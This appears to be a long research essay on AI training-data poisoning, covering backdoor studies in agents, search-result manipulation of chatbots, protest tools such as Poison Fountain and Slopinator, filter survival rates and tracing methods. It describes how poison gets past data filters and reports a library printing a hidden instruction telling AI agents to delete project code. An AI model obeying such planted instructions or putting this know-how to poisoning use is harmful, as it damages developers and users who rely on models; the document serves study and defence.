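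*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that warning was right. The researchers tried to make an AI agent issue a command chosen by the attacker while working on a user's computer, which is a far more dangerous result. They poisoned the initial training of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents. The backdoor survived when poison made up 0.1% of the training text. When the user's request naturally contained the trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 10.5% when an artificial trigger was planted in material that the agent read.

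In that experiment, however, 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, which contained about as much poisoned text as the 250 longer documents in the gibberish study, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run with the weaker, artificial trigger, so the natural trigger might work better. So far, 250 documents have been shown to be enough only for a simple behaviour, not for backdoors in general.

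Follow-up studies disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the agent experiment, the attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports the reverse for a milder manipulation, in which poisoned text made a model favour one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. After post-training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. One possible explanation, which neither experiment tested, is that post-training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which could correct a general bias, but never includes the secret trigger.

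Making a model worse in general is a different task from planting a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of poisoned and clean models and compared how well they predicted clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the share of training text that is poisoned, and Δ is the proportional increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. C and a are constants fitted to the results. If training behaved smoothly, a would normally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured values of a were not whole numbers, and they varied with the model's size and the length of training. Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of a few hundred documents.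 But they suggest that an attacker who wants to make models worse in general still has to poison a certain percentage of the training data. Most tarpit pages and false text served to crawlers have no trigger, so they can be expected to work in this general way, although false text about an obscure subject could do more damage to what a model learns about that subject.

### From a web page to the training data

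Even 250 documents have to get through a crawler and the filters that follow. The computational propaganda study estimated the odds for comments posted on other people's websites. Of comments planted on the 3.4% of crawled pages that carry them, 71.9% got through the software that extracts the text, and 5.5% of those then survived filtering:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to plant 250 documents. Automated posting could manage that, and most of the attempts would fail because the page had no comments. The true odds may be worse for the attacker, because the researchers simulated the comments on saved pages, where no moderator or spam filter could remove them. They also tested advertisements, which failed completely because the text that crawlers extract does not include adverts.

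Developers increasingly use synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, and this is a further obstacle to poisoning. When the same team had a model rewrite poisoned pages, the rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, studied models that learn from a poisoned model's answers. Fewer than 0.1% of those answers contained poison, mainly because few of the questions touched on the poisoned subject. The researchers then designed an attack that did spread this way, so synthetic data protects better against existing attacks than against an attacker who plans for it.

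### Steering chatbots through live search

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship that did not exist. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim within 24 hours, though Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it as fact.

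The chatbots almost certainly found the article through live search, not through training as the title of Schneier's post suggests. Developers do not retrain and release a model overnight because of one new web page. The false claim could therefore disappear from the chatbots' answers once Germain took the article down or search engines ranked it lower.

The trick was also easy because hardly anyone searches for the subject, which left Germain with no competition, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out. But plenty of commercial questions are nearly as obscure. Germain explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he got the idea from a tip that people were already doing this across the internet. Marketers call the legitimate version generative engine optimisation (GEO). *GEO Poisoning Can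 Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) reported that researchers had influenced chatbots' answers by manipulating public web pages.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an attack on systems that look up documents before answering. In experiments, the attack worked more than 90% of the time with only five planted documents for each targeted question.

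Some people poison web data as a protest or a joke. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning that had gained 46,000 followers since January. Misinformation groups of this kind once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into the AI search summary on DuckDuckGo, a search engine. Search summaries normally draw on current pages, so this too is weak evidence that anyone has changed a model's training.

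State propaganda is harder to classify. Analysts have accused the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, of publishing articles in bulk for chatbots to absorb. If a chatbot repeats one of the network's claims, the claim may come from its training or from a page it just looked up. An answer that cites the network's pages shows only that search found them. An investigator could check whether the claim came from training by asking the same question with search turned off.

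Live search can also mislead AI systems that do research. For *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah altered real datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and added misleading descriptions. They placed the altered copies in private repositories that looked public to the AI agents they were testing. Then, without mentioning any dataset, they asked agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to investigate each subject.

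In 49.56% of 450 runs, the agent's final report presented the false finding without a warning. Agents noticed the manipulation in only 6% of runs, and sometimes they questioned the genuine dataset while trusting the altered one. The altered data could push conclusions in either direction about equally well.

Gyevnár and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet observed this scenario outside the laboratory. The attack works when an agent retrieves the data, and it leaves the underlying model unchanged. Telling agents to check where a dataset came from and compare it with related ones was a fairly simple defence, and it reduced the attack's success rate to zero. No comparable check exists for a model that has already trained on bad data.

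### Which barriers remain

An attacker who can use live search needs little skill, and protective tools cannot lower that barrier much further. Germain needed only a website. Planting a backdoor in an agent takes more skill, because the attacker has to design something that survives training they cannot see. Wording mattered a great deal in the agent experiment, where one style of poisoned document produced the 92.7% success rate and another produced 3.2%. Image tools do not help with this, and a site owner who serves false text to crawlers learns little about planting a trigger.

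Security research teaches attackers more than artists' tools do. Carlini and colleagues published their methods in February 2023, months before Nightshade, and Hu and colleagues have released their code. Souly and colleagues withheld their code and data but defended publishing their results, arguing that an attacker has to choose the poison first and the developer can then inspect the data and the model.

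Access to training data is a more serious barrier, and one kind of protective tool could plausibly lower it. An attacker working alone has to buy expired domains or post comments in bulk. But anyone who runs or breaks into a service such as Poison Fountain could change the text that all its users' sites serve to crawlers, without persuading each owner to join a different attack. This risk follows from the design, and there is no sign in these studies that anyone has exploited it. It would matter only if enough of the text survived curation. Glaze and Nightshade do not create this risk, because they run on each artist's own computer.

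Motive probably explains more of the apparent shortage of attacks on training data. A fraudster who poisons a training set may wait months for a model that might not even be trained on the material, whereas a page written for live search can bring in customers the next day. People who want to damage AI companies have less reason to mind the wait. If approval of artists' poisoning encourages more of them to try, it will be because of the artists' justification rather than their technique.

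An attacker's fear of punishment depends partly on how they insert the poisoned data. Buying a domain leaves payment and registration records, and Carlini and colleagues used registration dates when they searched for attackers. Automated comments from throwaway accounts are harder to trace. A protective tool could give the attacker a more respectable explanation for any such records, though it would not remove them.

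## How the practice spread from artists to general sabotage

Between 2023 and 2026, people who objected to AI training went from altering their own pictures to altering their own websites, and a few went on to plant bad code where other programmers work. Approval of artists' poisoning may have given other people an excuse. The same order would also result if scraping angered artists first and site owners later, with neither group paying much attention to the other. To tell which explanation is right, one would have to check whether the later projects cited the artists' tools, reused their code or shared their users.

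### Pictures

The artists' tools had a forerunner in Fawkes, a University of Chicago program that cloaks faces against facial recognition. Kim Van Deun, an artist, had come across it when she wanted to protect photographs of herself on her website. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, she wrote to its makers to ask whether it could do the same for her art. The laboratory that made Fawkes released Glaze in March 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024.

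People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, as Zhang and colleagues note, and the University of Cambridge reported almost nine million downloads for both tools. Downloads are weak evidence of use, since one artist may download several versions and never post a treated picture. But they show that the idea of misleading a model with one's own work appealed to many people a year before the first well-known tarpit.

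### Websites

The tarpits grew out of a different grievance. A programmer called Aaron noticed that Facebook's crawler had made more than 30 million requests to his site, and he wanted to give robots.txt some "teeth". Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* reports that he borrowed the technique from computer security, where people already used tarpits against spammers. He released Nepenthes in January 2025 with a warning that it was aggressive malware. Site owners could also have it feed gibberish to trapped crawlers to try to poison a model.

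Bandwidth was only part of Aaron's motive. He told 404 Media that Nepenthes was also a sort of artwork, made out of rage at what the internet was becoming. He thought people could no longer boycott or vote their way out and had to start "causing real pain to those above". Unlike artists who use Glaze to protect their work, Aaron wanted to hurt somebody, and he said so a year before Poison Fountain appeared.

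Gergely Nagy, a developer who goes by algernon, released Iocaine the same month. Nagy told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the name comes from an undetectable poison in *The Princess Bride*, because only crawlers should ever see the program's output. According to Docs.rs' *iocaine 1.1.0*, the documentation for an early version, Nagy modelled it on Nepenthes but intended it for more aggressive use. A crawler reaches Nepenthes by following a link, whereas with Iocaine, software in front of the site sends AI crawlers to generated garbage and everyone else to the real pages.

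Iocaine later became milder. The documentation for a recent version, Docs.rs' *iocaine 3.5.0*, presents it as a defence that reduces the load crawlers put on a server without burdening ordinary visitors. It still carries the slogan "The deadliest poison known to AI", but its stated purpose is now close to that of an ordinary bot blocker.

By the end of January 2025, there were enough of these programs for activists to compile a list. Algorithmic Sabotage's *Sabot in the Age of AI* (2025) lists ten of them as sabotage and "intentional data poisoning", and warns that they are malicious by design. Several are described as modeled on earlier programs. Iocaine follows Nepenthes, and a program that replaces part of a site's text with nonsense follows quixotic. The list does not include Glaze or Nightshade. The compilers may have wanted only programs that run on web servers, but they evidently saw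 no need to cite Nightshade, the best-known poisoning tool, to justify the others.

ShieldFont has a much closer connection to the artists' tools. It is a free, open-source typeface from Seneda & Abrucio, a Brazilian design studio, and Playtype, a type foundry in Copenhagen. Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* dates its launch to October 2025, but the design press was still presenting it as new the following summer, as in Foley's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* (2026), published at the end of July.

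The font works because most crawlers read a page's source code, not the text that a browser displays. The site owner puts wrong words into the source code in selected places, and the font displays the right ones to human readers. It does this with substitution rules, which type designers normally use to join pairs of letters neatly. The crawler therefore stores a subtly false version of the page.

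The font avoids the problem that prevents Nightshade's disguise from working in text, where changing a word normally changes what people read. It probably gives a hostile poisoner little new ability, because anyone who runs a website can already send crawlers a different page. A scraper that reads the text from a screenshot would get the true version. Search engines that read the source code might well get the false version, so the font could harm people who never trained a model.

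The Dieline's *ShieldFont is a Typeface That Poisons AI Crawlers* presents the typeface as a counterpart for writers to Nightshade, which is for visual artists. That comparison is the journalist's and may not be the designers'. TechSpot instead presents the font as a response to the limits of robots.txt, which works only if bots comply with it.

### Poison Fountain

The earlier efforts were all meant, at least partly, to protect someone's work or server. Poison Fountain began around the turn of 2026 with a different purpose. Its website states that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species", a view it credits to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and adds, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Futurism quoted the statement in January and reported that the project's goal was for site owners to feed crawlers a practically endless supply of bad training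 data.

The founders are anonymous. One of them told the technology news site The Register that the members worked for major US AI companies and that the situation was "escalating in a way the public is not generally aware of". Nobody outside the group has confirmed where they work. The same person argued that regulation had come too late because the technology had already spread worldwide, and that only weapons such as Poison Fountain remained.

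A site owner joins by changing the web server's settings. When the server recognises a crawler, it passes the request to Poison Fountain, which generates a new piece of faulty text or code and sends it back through the owner's site. Other visitors get the normal pages. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer had published ready-made settings for several common servers and a copy of the feed on the anonymity network Tor. Owners can also hide links to the material in their pages.

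Owners of participating sites do not choose what their sites serve. Between February and June 2026, the developer announced 11 new versions of the generator, and each took effect on every participating site without any action by its owner. In January, a programmer on the discussion site Hacker News had warned that a server that blindly relays someone else's output might end up hosting material its owner did not want to host.

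Poison Fountain depends heavily on one person, although it presents itself as a movement. In February 2026 the developer set up a Reddit community for it, r/PoisonFountain. Zhang and colleagues attributed 53.6% of the 291 posts with identifiable authors, and 22.9% of the 3,182 comments, to the developer's account. Claims that the poison works appeared in 39.5% of the threads and doubts in 16.3%, as might be expected in a forum the developer runs. Most of the other participants promoted the service, discussed it or questioned it.

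It is unclear how many sites have joined Poison Fountain, and owners have good reason not to disclose that they have. The researchers traced addresses that Reddit users had disclosed and found one independent Poison Fountain site among them, which Common Crawl had no record of visiting.

SC Media reported that Poison Fountain drew on research showing that a small amount of poisoned data can do serious damage. A Hacker News commenter identified the research as the 250-document study, which the UK's AI Security Institute had announced as a warning that "almost anyone" could create such material. The same commenter pointed out that the study's poison relied on a fixed trigger phrase, whereas Poison Fountain has no trigger and serves different errors every time. The study that gave the founders confidence therefore did not test their method.

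The published statement does not mention artists, copyright or consent, but some readers made the connection themselves. In atomic128's Hacker News thread *Poison Fountain*, which received 147 points, one user took the project for a kind of DRM that would give real data to companies that pay and poisoned data to those that steal. Another replied that the site did not read that way and seemed simply to be announcing that AI was a threat. The news site Futurism also drew the parallel, describing Poison Fountain as an attempt to do something similar to the software that artists use on their pictures, but on a huge scale.

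Supporters in the thread also gave reasons that did not depend on harm to artists. One hoped people would stop trusting chatbots as soon as possible. Another argued that every month in which AI gets worse gives people another month to stop it. When somebody asked what would happen if a poisoned model gave fatal medical advice, people replied that whoever relied on the model would be responsible.

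### Places where other people work

Other programmers soon built on Poison Fountain. Miasma, a program released in March 2026, traps crawlers and feeds them poisoned material. This material comes from Poison Fountain by default, according to the settings listed in Docs.rs' *miasma 0.1.14*. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for web forums, uses the same source and puts hidden links to it on every page shown to logged-out visitors.

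The forum add-on has a narrower purpose than its source. It uses the output of a project meant to damage AI in general to punish scrapers that break the rules. By default it lists the poisoned pages in robots.txt as off limits, so a crawler that obeys the file should never collect them. Its author describes the target as scrapers "that do not play nice".

In the Hacker News thread in January, one user wondered what would happen if somebody flooded GitHub with a few thousand plausible repositories containing poisoned files. Four months later, an anonymous programmer published Slopinator, a tool for doing this. It takes faulty code from Poison Fountain, uses a language model to disguise it as a genuine project and uploads the result. According to the description that atomic128 shared as *Slopinator* (2026), the programmer hopes to wreck future models and make AI developers wary of training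 on code from GitHub. The programmer says Slopinator is not affiliated with Poison Fountain, but the account that promoted it on Hacker News had also posted Poison Fountain there.

Artists usually post poisoned pictures under their own names, among work they want people to see. Slopinator's author admits that using the tool breaks GitHub's terms of service, and tells users to hide their identities. The tool's audience has been tiny so far. An archived copy of the Hacker News post about it shows four points and two comments.

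In a related case, OSNews reported that jqwik, a real and useful shared library for testing Java software, printed a hidden instruction each time it ran, telling any AI agent that read the output to delete the project's jqwik tests and code. Most programmers would not have noticed, because their screens did not display the line. The instruction targeted agents at work and involved no training data, so it was not data poisoning. Any loss would fall directly on the programmer who had let an agent use the library. The OSNews writer saw it as an escalation from the bans, bot blockers and mazes that open-source developers had used until then.

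r/poisonai, the Reddit group behind the false report that Donald Trump had died of rabies, presents itself partly as a joke. In one of its posts, Trump caught the disease from a 205-year-old vice president. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company had taken no action against the community because it was "clearly satire", a reason unrelated to sympathy for artists.

In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described this activity as a movement that was both a protest and a security concern. "Movement" may be too strong a word for a handful of programmers and a popular joke.

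### What Reddit users discuss

Zhang and colleagues provide the only large measurement of how common these practices are in the communities that care most about them. They collected 931,640 posts, dated up to mid-June 2026, from 25 communities. Fifteen of these communities oppose AI, four support it, two host debates between the sides, and four discuss AI in general. The team searched the posts for 46 tools and actions and found 23,913 candidates. A language model then read each candidate and classified 3,312 as proposing, sharing or seriously discussing a concrete action against AI. Its classifications closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 378 candidates, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

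Only 151 of the 3,312 posts, or 4.6%, concerned data poisoning. Another 64 concerned tarpits.

The 4.6% figure depends partly on how poisoning is defined. The researchers filed most posts about Nightshade under image cloaking, because it works by altering images. If every mention of Nightshade counted as poisoning, the share would be roughly 19%. But the search also missed most posts about actions that have no named tool. A check of 2,000 posts it had passed over suggested that it found nearly all the posts about cloaking and tarpits, but only 9% of those about opting out of training. Including the missed posts would lower poisoning's share.

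The choice of communities leaves a bigger gap. The 25 studied include r/PoisonFountain, which had 306 posts, but not r/poisonai, with 46,000 followers. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about people who argue over AI but very little about people who poison it for fun.

Among posts about cloaking, poisoning and tarpits, most take no side (percentages are rounded):

| Type of community | Posts | Recommend the tool | Explain how to use it | Criticise it | Only discuss it |
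|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against AI | 544 | 31% | 8% | 3% | 59% |
| Mixed | 132 | 14% | 3% | 11% | 71% |
| For AI | 63 | 13% | 5% | 22% | 60% |
| General | 94 | 29% | 0% | 7% | 64% |

Nearly all the practical guidance in the communities opposed to AI was about cloaking images. In those communities, 46.1% of the threads announcing a new tool contained some scepticism about it. Across all the communities, the researchers examined 465 threads about nine tools and found 57 in which somebody claimed to have used one.

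Communities that direct more of their abuse at supporters of AI talk more about cloaking, poisoning and tarpits, although mostly about cloaking. This link between hostility and talk of sabotage disappears among individuals. After accounting for how much people post and where, Zhang and colleagues found that those who wrote about actions against AI were somewhat less likely than others to post abuse. Many of them were just exchanging information about a tool.

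These figures come only from what people wrote on Reddit. A fraudster or a state propagandist has no reason to announce a plan there, so the figures don't measure how much hostile poisoning goes on. They do show that, two years after Nightshade's release, its very large following had not led to a comparable one for false text and planted code.

### Whether the artists' example mattered

The clearest evidence for the justification route is an essay by Bailey, a site owner. Bailey decided that blocking crawlers would be an endless contest, since scrapers can always find a way around a block, and chose "a Luddite approach" instead, meaning calculated protest against machines that devalue skilled work. The first example Bailey gives is Nightshade, a tool for artists, which Bailey found encouraging even though the website's problem was not the copying of pictures.

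The essay also shows that Bailey turned to poisoning because blocking had failed. Aaron's reasons for building Nepenthes were similar, and so was TechSpot's case for ShieldFont. In each case, a harsher remedy appealed to someone after a milder one had disappointed them. If that is the main reason the practice spread, disapproving of Nightshade would not have prevented the tarpits, but crawlers might have prevented them by obeying robots.txt.

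The same reasoning can lead people to go further than Nightshade. In *AI poisoning*, a survey of these methods for Polish readers, Wilkowski (2026) finds the artists' tools too limited to matter, since each artist has to know about them and developers can adapt. He reasons that an effective attack would have to make AI useless for everyone, at least in some important applications, and then discusses attacks on training data. He doubts that any of this amounts to resistance, but a reader who shares the artists' anger could draw a more destructive conclusion from his argument. In that case, the weakness of Glaze and Nightshade would encourage sabotage more than their popularity would.

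The code of the later tools suggests that they did not develop from the artists' tools. Glaze and Nightshade are closed-source programs for images, and none of the later tools contains any part of them. The text tools often borrow from one another. Iocaine copies the idea of Nepenthes, and Miasma, the forum add-on and Slopinator all use Poison Fountain's feed.

The 21 communities that take sides on AI, or exist to argue about it, produced 91.3% of the posts about image cloaking and 82.8% of those about data poisoning, so the two practices have much the same audience. But because these are shares of posts, they can't show whether anyone moved from one practice to the other.

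Poison Fountain is the most important case because it is openly hostile to AI as such and others have built on it. By its own account, it was motivated by fear of AI and drew its confidence from security research. That account may be incomplete, since a founder who had watched the public applaud Nightshade may have expected less condemnation. Yet it is hard to find a step in the project's history that needed Nightshade to come first. The artists' example clearly did lead strangers to read the project sympathetically, and some saw a defence of creators in its text, which never mentions them.

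More generally, people who see one rule broken may become more willing to break others. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg tested this in Groningen in *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008). In one experiment, they hung flyers on bicycles parked in an alley with a sign forbidding graffiti. When the walls were clean, 33% of the cyclists dropped the flyer on the ground, compared with 69% when the walls had graffiti on them. In another, they left an envelope sticking out of a mailbox with a five-euro note visible inside. About 13% of passers-by stole it when the mailbox was clean, and 27% did when the mailbox had graffiti on it.

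Wicherts and Bakker (2014) criticised the methods and statistics of these experiments. In *Disorder, Social Capital, and Norm Violation*, Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015) ran three more field experiments and found the effect again, but only where the person breaking the rule had little at stake.

The results carry over to data poisoning only in part. A cyclist sees the graffiti, but Nightshade's makers want nobody to notice a treated picture, so people hear about the practice rather than see it. The cyclist also knows that graffiti is forbidden, whereas many of Nightshade's admirers think that the AI company broke the rule and the artist is enforcing it. They might conclude that retaliation is acceptable without concluding that all rule-breaking is. Most importantly, the results are limited to low stakes. That fits a Hacker News user who had been planning to delete some old social media accounts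 and, after reading about Poison Fountain, thought of filling them with false history instead. It does not fit Slopinator, which requires false accounts and a lot of preparation, and it fits a paid propagandist even less. If approval of artists' poisoning does recruit people, they will probably be site owners who paste a few lines into a server's settings, and the harm they do will depend on who controls the feed those lines connect to.

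## What tolerated poison does to data cleaning and to tracing attackers

Protective poison can hide an attacker only if it reaches the data that developers clean and search. Zhang and colleagues looked for the output of Poison Fountain, Nepenthes and Iocaine in a public archive of the web, ran it through four public sets of filters, and searched for it in a dataset that anyone can download.

### From crawler to dataset

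A web page passes through several programs before a model trains on it, and each one checks something different.

| Stage | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| Crawling | Whether the site allows the visit (if the crawler obeys robots.txt) and whether the server responds |
| Archiving | Whether the stored copy still matches what the crawler downloaded |
| Extraction | Which parts of the page are the main text |
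| Language filtering | Whether the text is in the language the developer wants |
| Quality filtering | Whether the text looks like ordinary prose, or like pages the developer considers good |
| Removing duplicates | Whether the dataset already holds nearly the same text |

Computer code goes through a similar sequence of filters, which check for duplicates, machine-generated files and odd formatting. The software never tests whether a statement is true or a program works.

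Common Crawl publishes what its crawler collects, while AI companies don't. The researchers gathered 173 possible addresses from Reddit and kept eight that people had disclosed as serving generated content. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of the eight. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's homemade tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain.

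The tools' developers run all three sites, so the figures don't show that ordinary site owners have got anything into the archive. The figures also exclude 4,353 documents from two other sites run by Iocaine's developer, because no Reddit post had disclosed those sites. Together these documents are a tiny part of the archive, and almost all are tarpit text, not deliberately false text from Poison Fountain. The 14 from Poison Fountain, which share no trigger, are a much weaker threat than the 250 documents in the backdoor study.

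The team searched part of FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models, to see whether any of this had reached a finished dataset. FineWeb ends in mid-2025, so only Nepenthes, of the three sources, could appear in it. The two monthly crawls they searched contained 36 stored Nepenthes pages, and one of those pages was among FineWeb's 443 million documents from those crawls. The page describes something as "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page in 36 is close to the 3% of archived Nepenthes pages that passed the team's copy of FineWeb's filters in tests.

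### Filters that judge form

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the filters used to create three public text datasets, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, and measured how much of each kind of text passed the filtering.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes (trained on web text) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
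| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text survived FineWeb's filters less often than ordinary English web pages did, and C4's filters about as often. Of the ordinary pages that passed the language filter, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. Poison Fountain seems to do better when compared with the whole unfiltered web, mostly because fewer than a third of those pages were in English.

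FineWeb's filters removed most of the false text, but they did not detect that it was false. Most of this text imitates technical documentation, and the rule that rejected it rejected genuine documentation even more often. Filters trained to recognise good pages were no more reliable. DCLM-baseline's quality scorer, used alone, passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

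Whether tarpit text gets through data filters also depends on its format. Nepenthes and the blogger's tarpit both produce meaningless text by chaining words that often follow one another, but 69.1% of the blogger's archived pages passed FineWeb's filters, compared with 3.0% of those from Nepenthes. When the researchers rebuilt the blogger's page format and filled it with other meaningless text, most of that passed too.

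The results for code are more worrying. Three researchers read 164 code files from Poison Fountain and judged 66.5% of them defective, meaning they contained broken logic, a false claim, or a command that did not exist or was misused. Filters modelled on those of StarCoder2, a public code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

For 1,000 such files, the arithmetic is roughly:

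Before filtering: 1,000 × 0.665 = 665 defective files

Files kept: 1,000 × 0.936 = 936

Of the files kept, 65.2% are defective: 936 × 0.652 ≈ 610

The filters remove about 55 of the 665 defective files and 9 of the 335 sound ones. With so few files audited, that difference in rates could easily be due to chance. A developer who trained on the filtered data would still be using about 610 defective files.

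Simple automatic checks would not help much. Poison Fountain's code was almost always grammatically valid, and its Python files referred to nonexistent standard commands about as often as genuine files did. The team also asked six language models to find the defects. The models often missed errors that only show up when one reads the whole file, so their agreement with the human readers ranged from only 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026, so a developer who paid for a better one might catch more.

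It is still unknown how much harm this does. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output, and they had no access to any company's private filters. Their code result also assumes that somebody uploads the files to public repositories, where code datasets come from. Slopinator does that, but few people seem to use it.

### Whether protective poison hides an attacker

Filters that ignore correctness let hostile poison through as well. Zhang and colleagues tested three published attacks already shown to work on models, and the poisoned versions survived filtering at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean ones. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 5.5% of planted comments got through filtering, compared with 7.2% of the natural comments they replaced. If nobody checks the data for correctness, attackers gain little extra cover from protesters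 who also poison it.

Cover would matter more to a developer who did look for poison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset has 10 million documents, 100 of them hostile. A detector flags 80% of poisoned documents, whether hostile or protective, and mistakenly flags one clean document in 100,000. The chance that a flagged document is hostile is:

P(hostile | flagged) = dH ÷ (dH + dB + fC)

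H, B and C are the numbers of hostile, protective and clean documents, d is the share of poison the detector flags, and f is its false alarm rate.

| Invented example | With 100 protective documents | With 10,000 protective documents |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile documents flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Protective documents flagged | 80 | 8,000 |
| Clean documents flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that a flagged document is hostile | 31% | 1% |

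An investigator with time to read 260 flagged documents would find all 80 hostile ones in the first case, but only two or three in the second. The detector catches the same 80 either way, so a developer who deletes everything it flags is equally safe in both cases. In this example, protective poison makes it harder to find out who is attacking and how, but does not help the attack itself.

The investigator's job gets easier if a second test can recognise protective poison. If that test set aside 99% of the 8,000 flagged protective documents, 80 would remain and the chance would return to 31%. This approach suits Nightshade pictures because LightShed recognises nearly all of them.

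Poison Fountain's output is hard to recognise. Zhang and colleagues looked for a distinctive string that would identify the service's text wherever it turned up, but the only strings that recurred were ordinary material such as licence notices. Each error they had confirmed by hand appeared only once in 2,000 documents, because the service writes something new for each request. A program for spotting invented names in code wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names. Attackers could therefore hide their own poison much more easily behind Poison Fountain's output than behind Nightshade's, although so little of Poison Fountain's output has turned up in Common Crawl that it offers little cover for now.

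Widespread poison could also weaken some detectors directly. Many of them compare new data with a small reference set the developer believes is clean. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite earlier tests in which five such methods broke down when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned. One did worse than guessing when a single picture in a set of 100 was poisoned. Poisoned pictures are also hard to remove by eye, especially when their labels look correct, as Nightshade's do. Professional inspectors in the same tests missed more than 86% of the correctly labelled ones. Nightshade might do less damage to a search for an unrelated backdoor, but it would make a clean reference set harder to assemble.

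### Tracing an attack back to its source

An investigator can also trace a harmful output back to the training data. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a system that does this for models that suggest code to programmers. When a user reports a dangerous suggestion, a language model first summarises what makes it unsafe. The system then finds the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model checks whether each one contains the same flaw.

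In the main tests, the researchers hid 20 to 140 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while most of the ten older methods missed more than half. Each trace cost about 33 cents. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer found, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

One of their experiments is directly relevant to whether other poison can hide an attacker's files. They put four different attacks into the training data, let only one of them cause the bad suggestion, and used CodeTracer to find the files responsible. It consistently picked the right ones. The other poison also consisted of backdoors, so the result doesn't strictly apply to general junk. But junk should be easier to rule out, because most of it would not contain the flaw the user reported.

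*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a different tracing method that identified backdoor examples with nearly perfect precision, but it searched only 5,000 examples, 5% of which were poisoned.

Both methods search the data used for fine-tuning, which is much smaller than a web-scale corpus. They also work only after somebody has noticed the bad behaviour. Gao and colleagues assumed that users report honestly, but warn that an attacker could file a false report to cast suspicion on clean files, and suggest that a person review the reports.

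After someone finds a poisoned file, crawl records can help identify who is responsible, as they did with the Nepenthes page in FineWeb, whose timestamp matched Common Crawl's to the second. But with a service such as Poison Fountain, the address in the record belongs to a site owner who passed on someone else's text. If an attacker took over the feed, the records would lead to those site owners instead of the attacker.

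An attacker who was caught could still claim to be protesting, but how believable that is depends on the poison. An artist has no obvious reason to plant a secret phrase that makes a model suggest insecure code, or to make it prefer one aircraft manufacturer. An attacker would also struggle to claim self-defence for material posted on other people's pages. The claim is most believable for general errors served from one's own site, which look the same whether the owner wants to punish scrapers or harm the model's users. Tolerating that kind of poison gives an attacker more deniability than tolerating Nightshade does, but mainly for cruder attacks.

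### Whether poisoning has made developers more careful

Mild poisoning might instead make everyone safer. If developers keep finding nonsense in their data, they have a reason to check its source and accuracy, and those checks would also catch some hostile poison. It is better for developers to learn that they need such checks from a blogger's tarpit than from a hostile attack. *Scraping the Web?*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, predicted that teams building crawlers would respond to decoy pages with AI models that detect them.

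There is little sign so far that this prediction has come true for training data. Nightshade did prompt researchers to build better detectors, but a program that detects Nightshade's patterns won't find a false claim about vaccines. The four sets of filters that Zhang and colleagues tested all predate the first well-known tarpits, so those tests can't show how developers responded to tarpits. Dolma 3, the public text dataset whose filters the computational propaganda study used, is a better test because it came out in late 2025, almost two years after Nightshade. Its filters still assessed whole documents for quality and had no step designed to find planted text.

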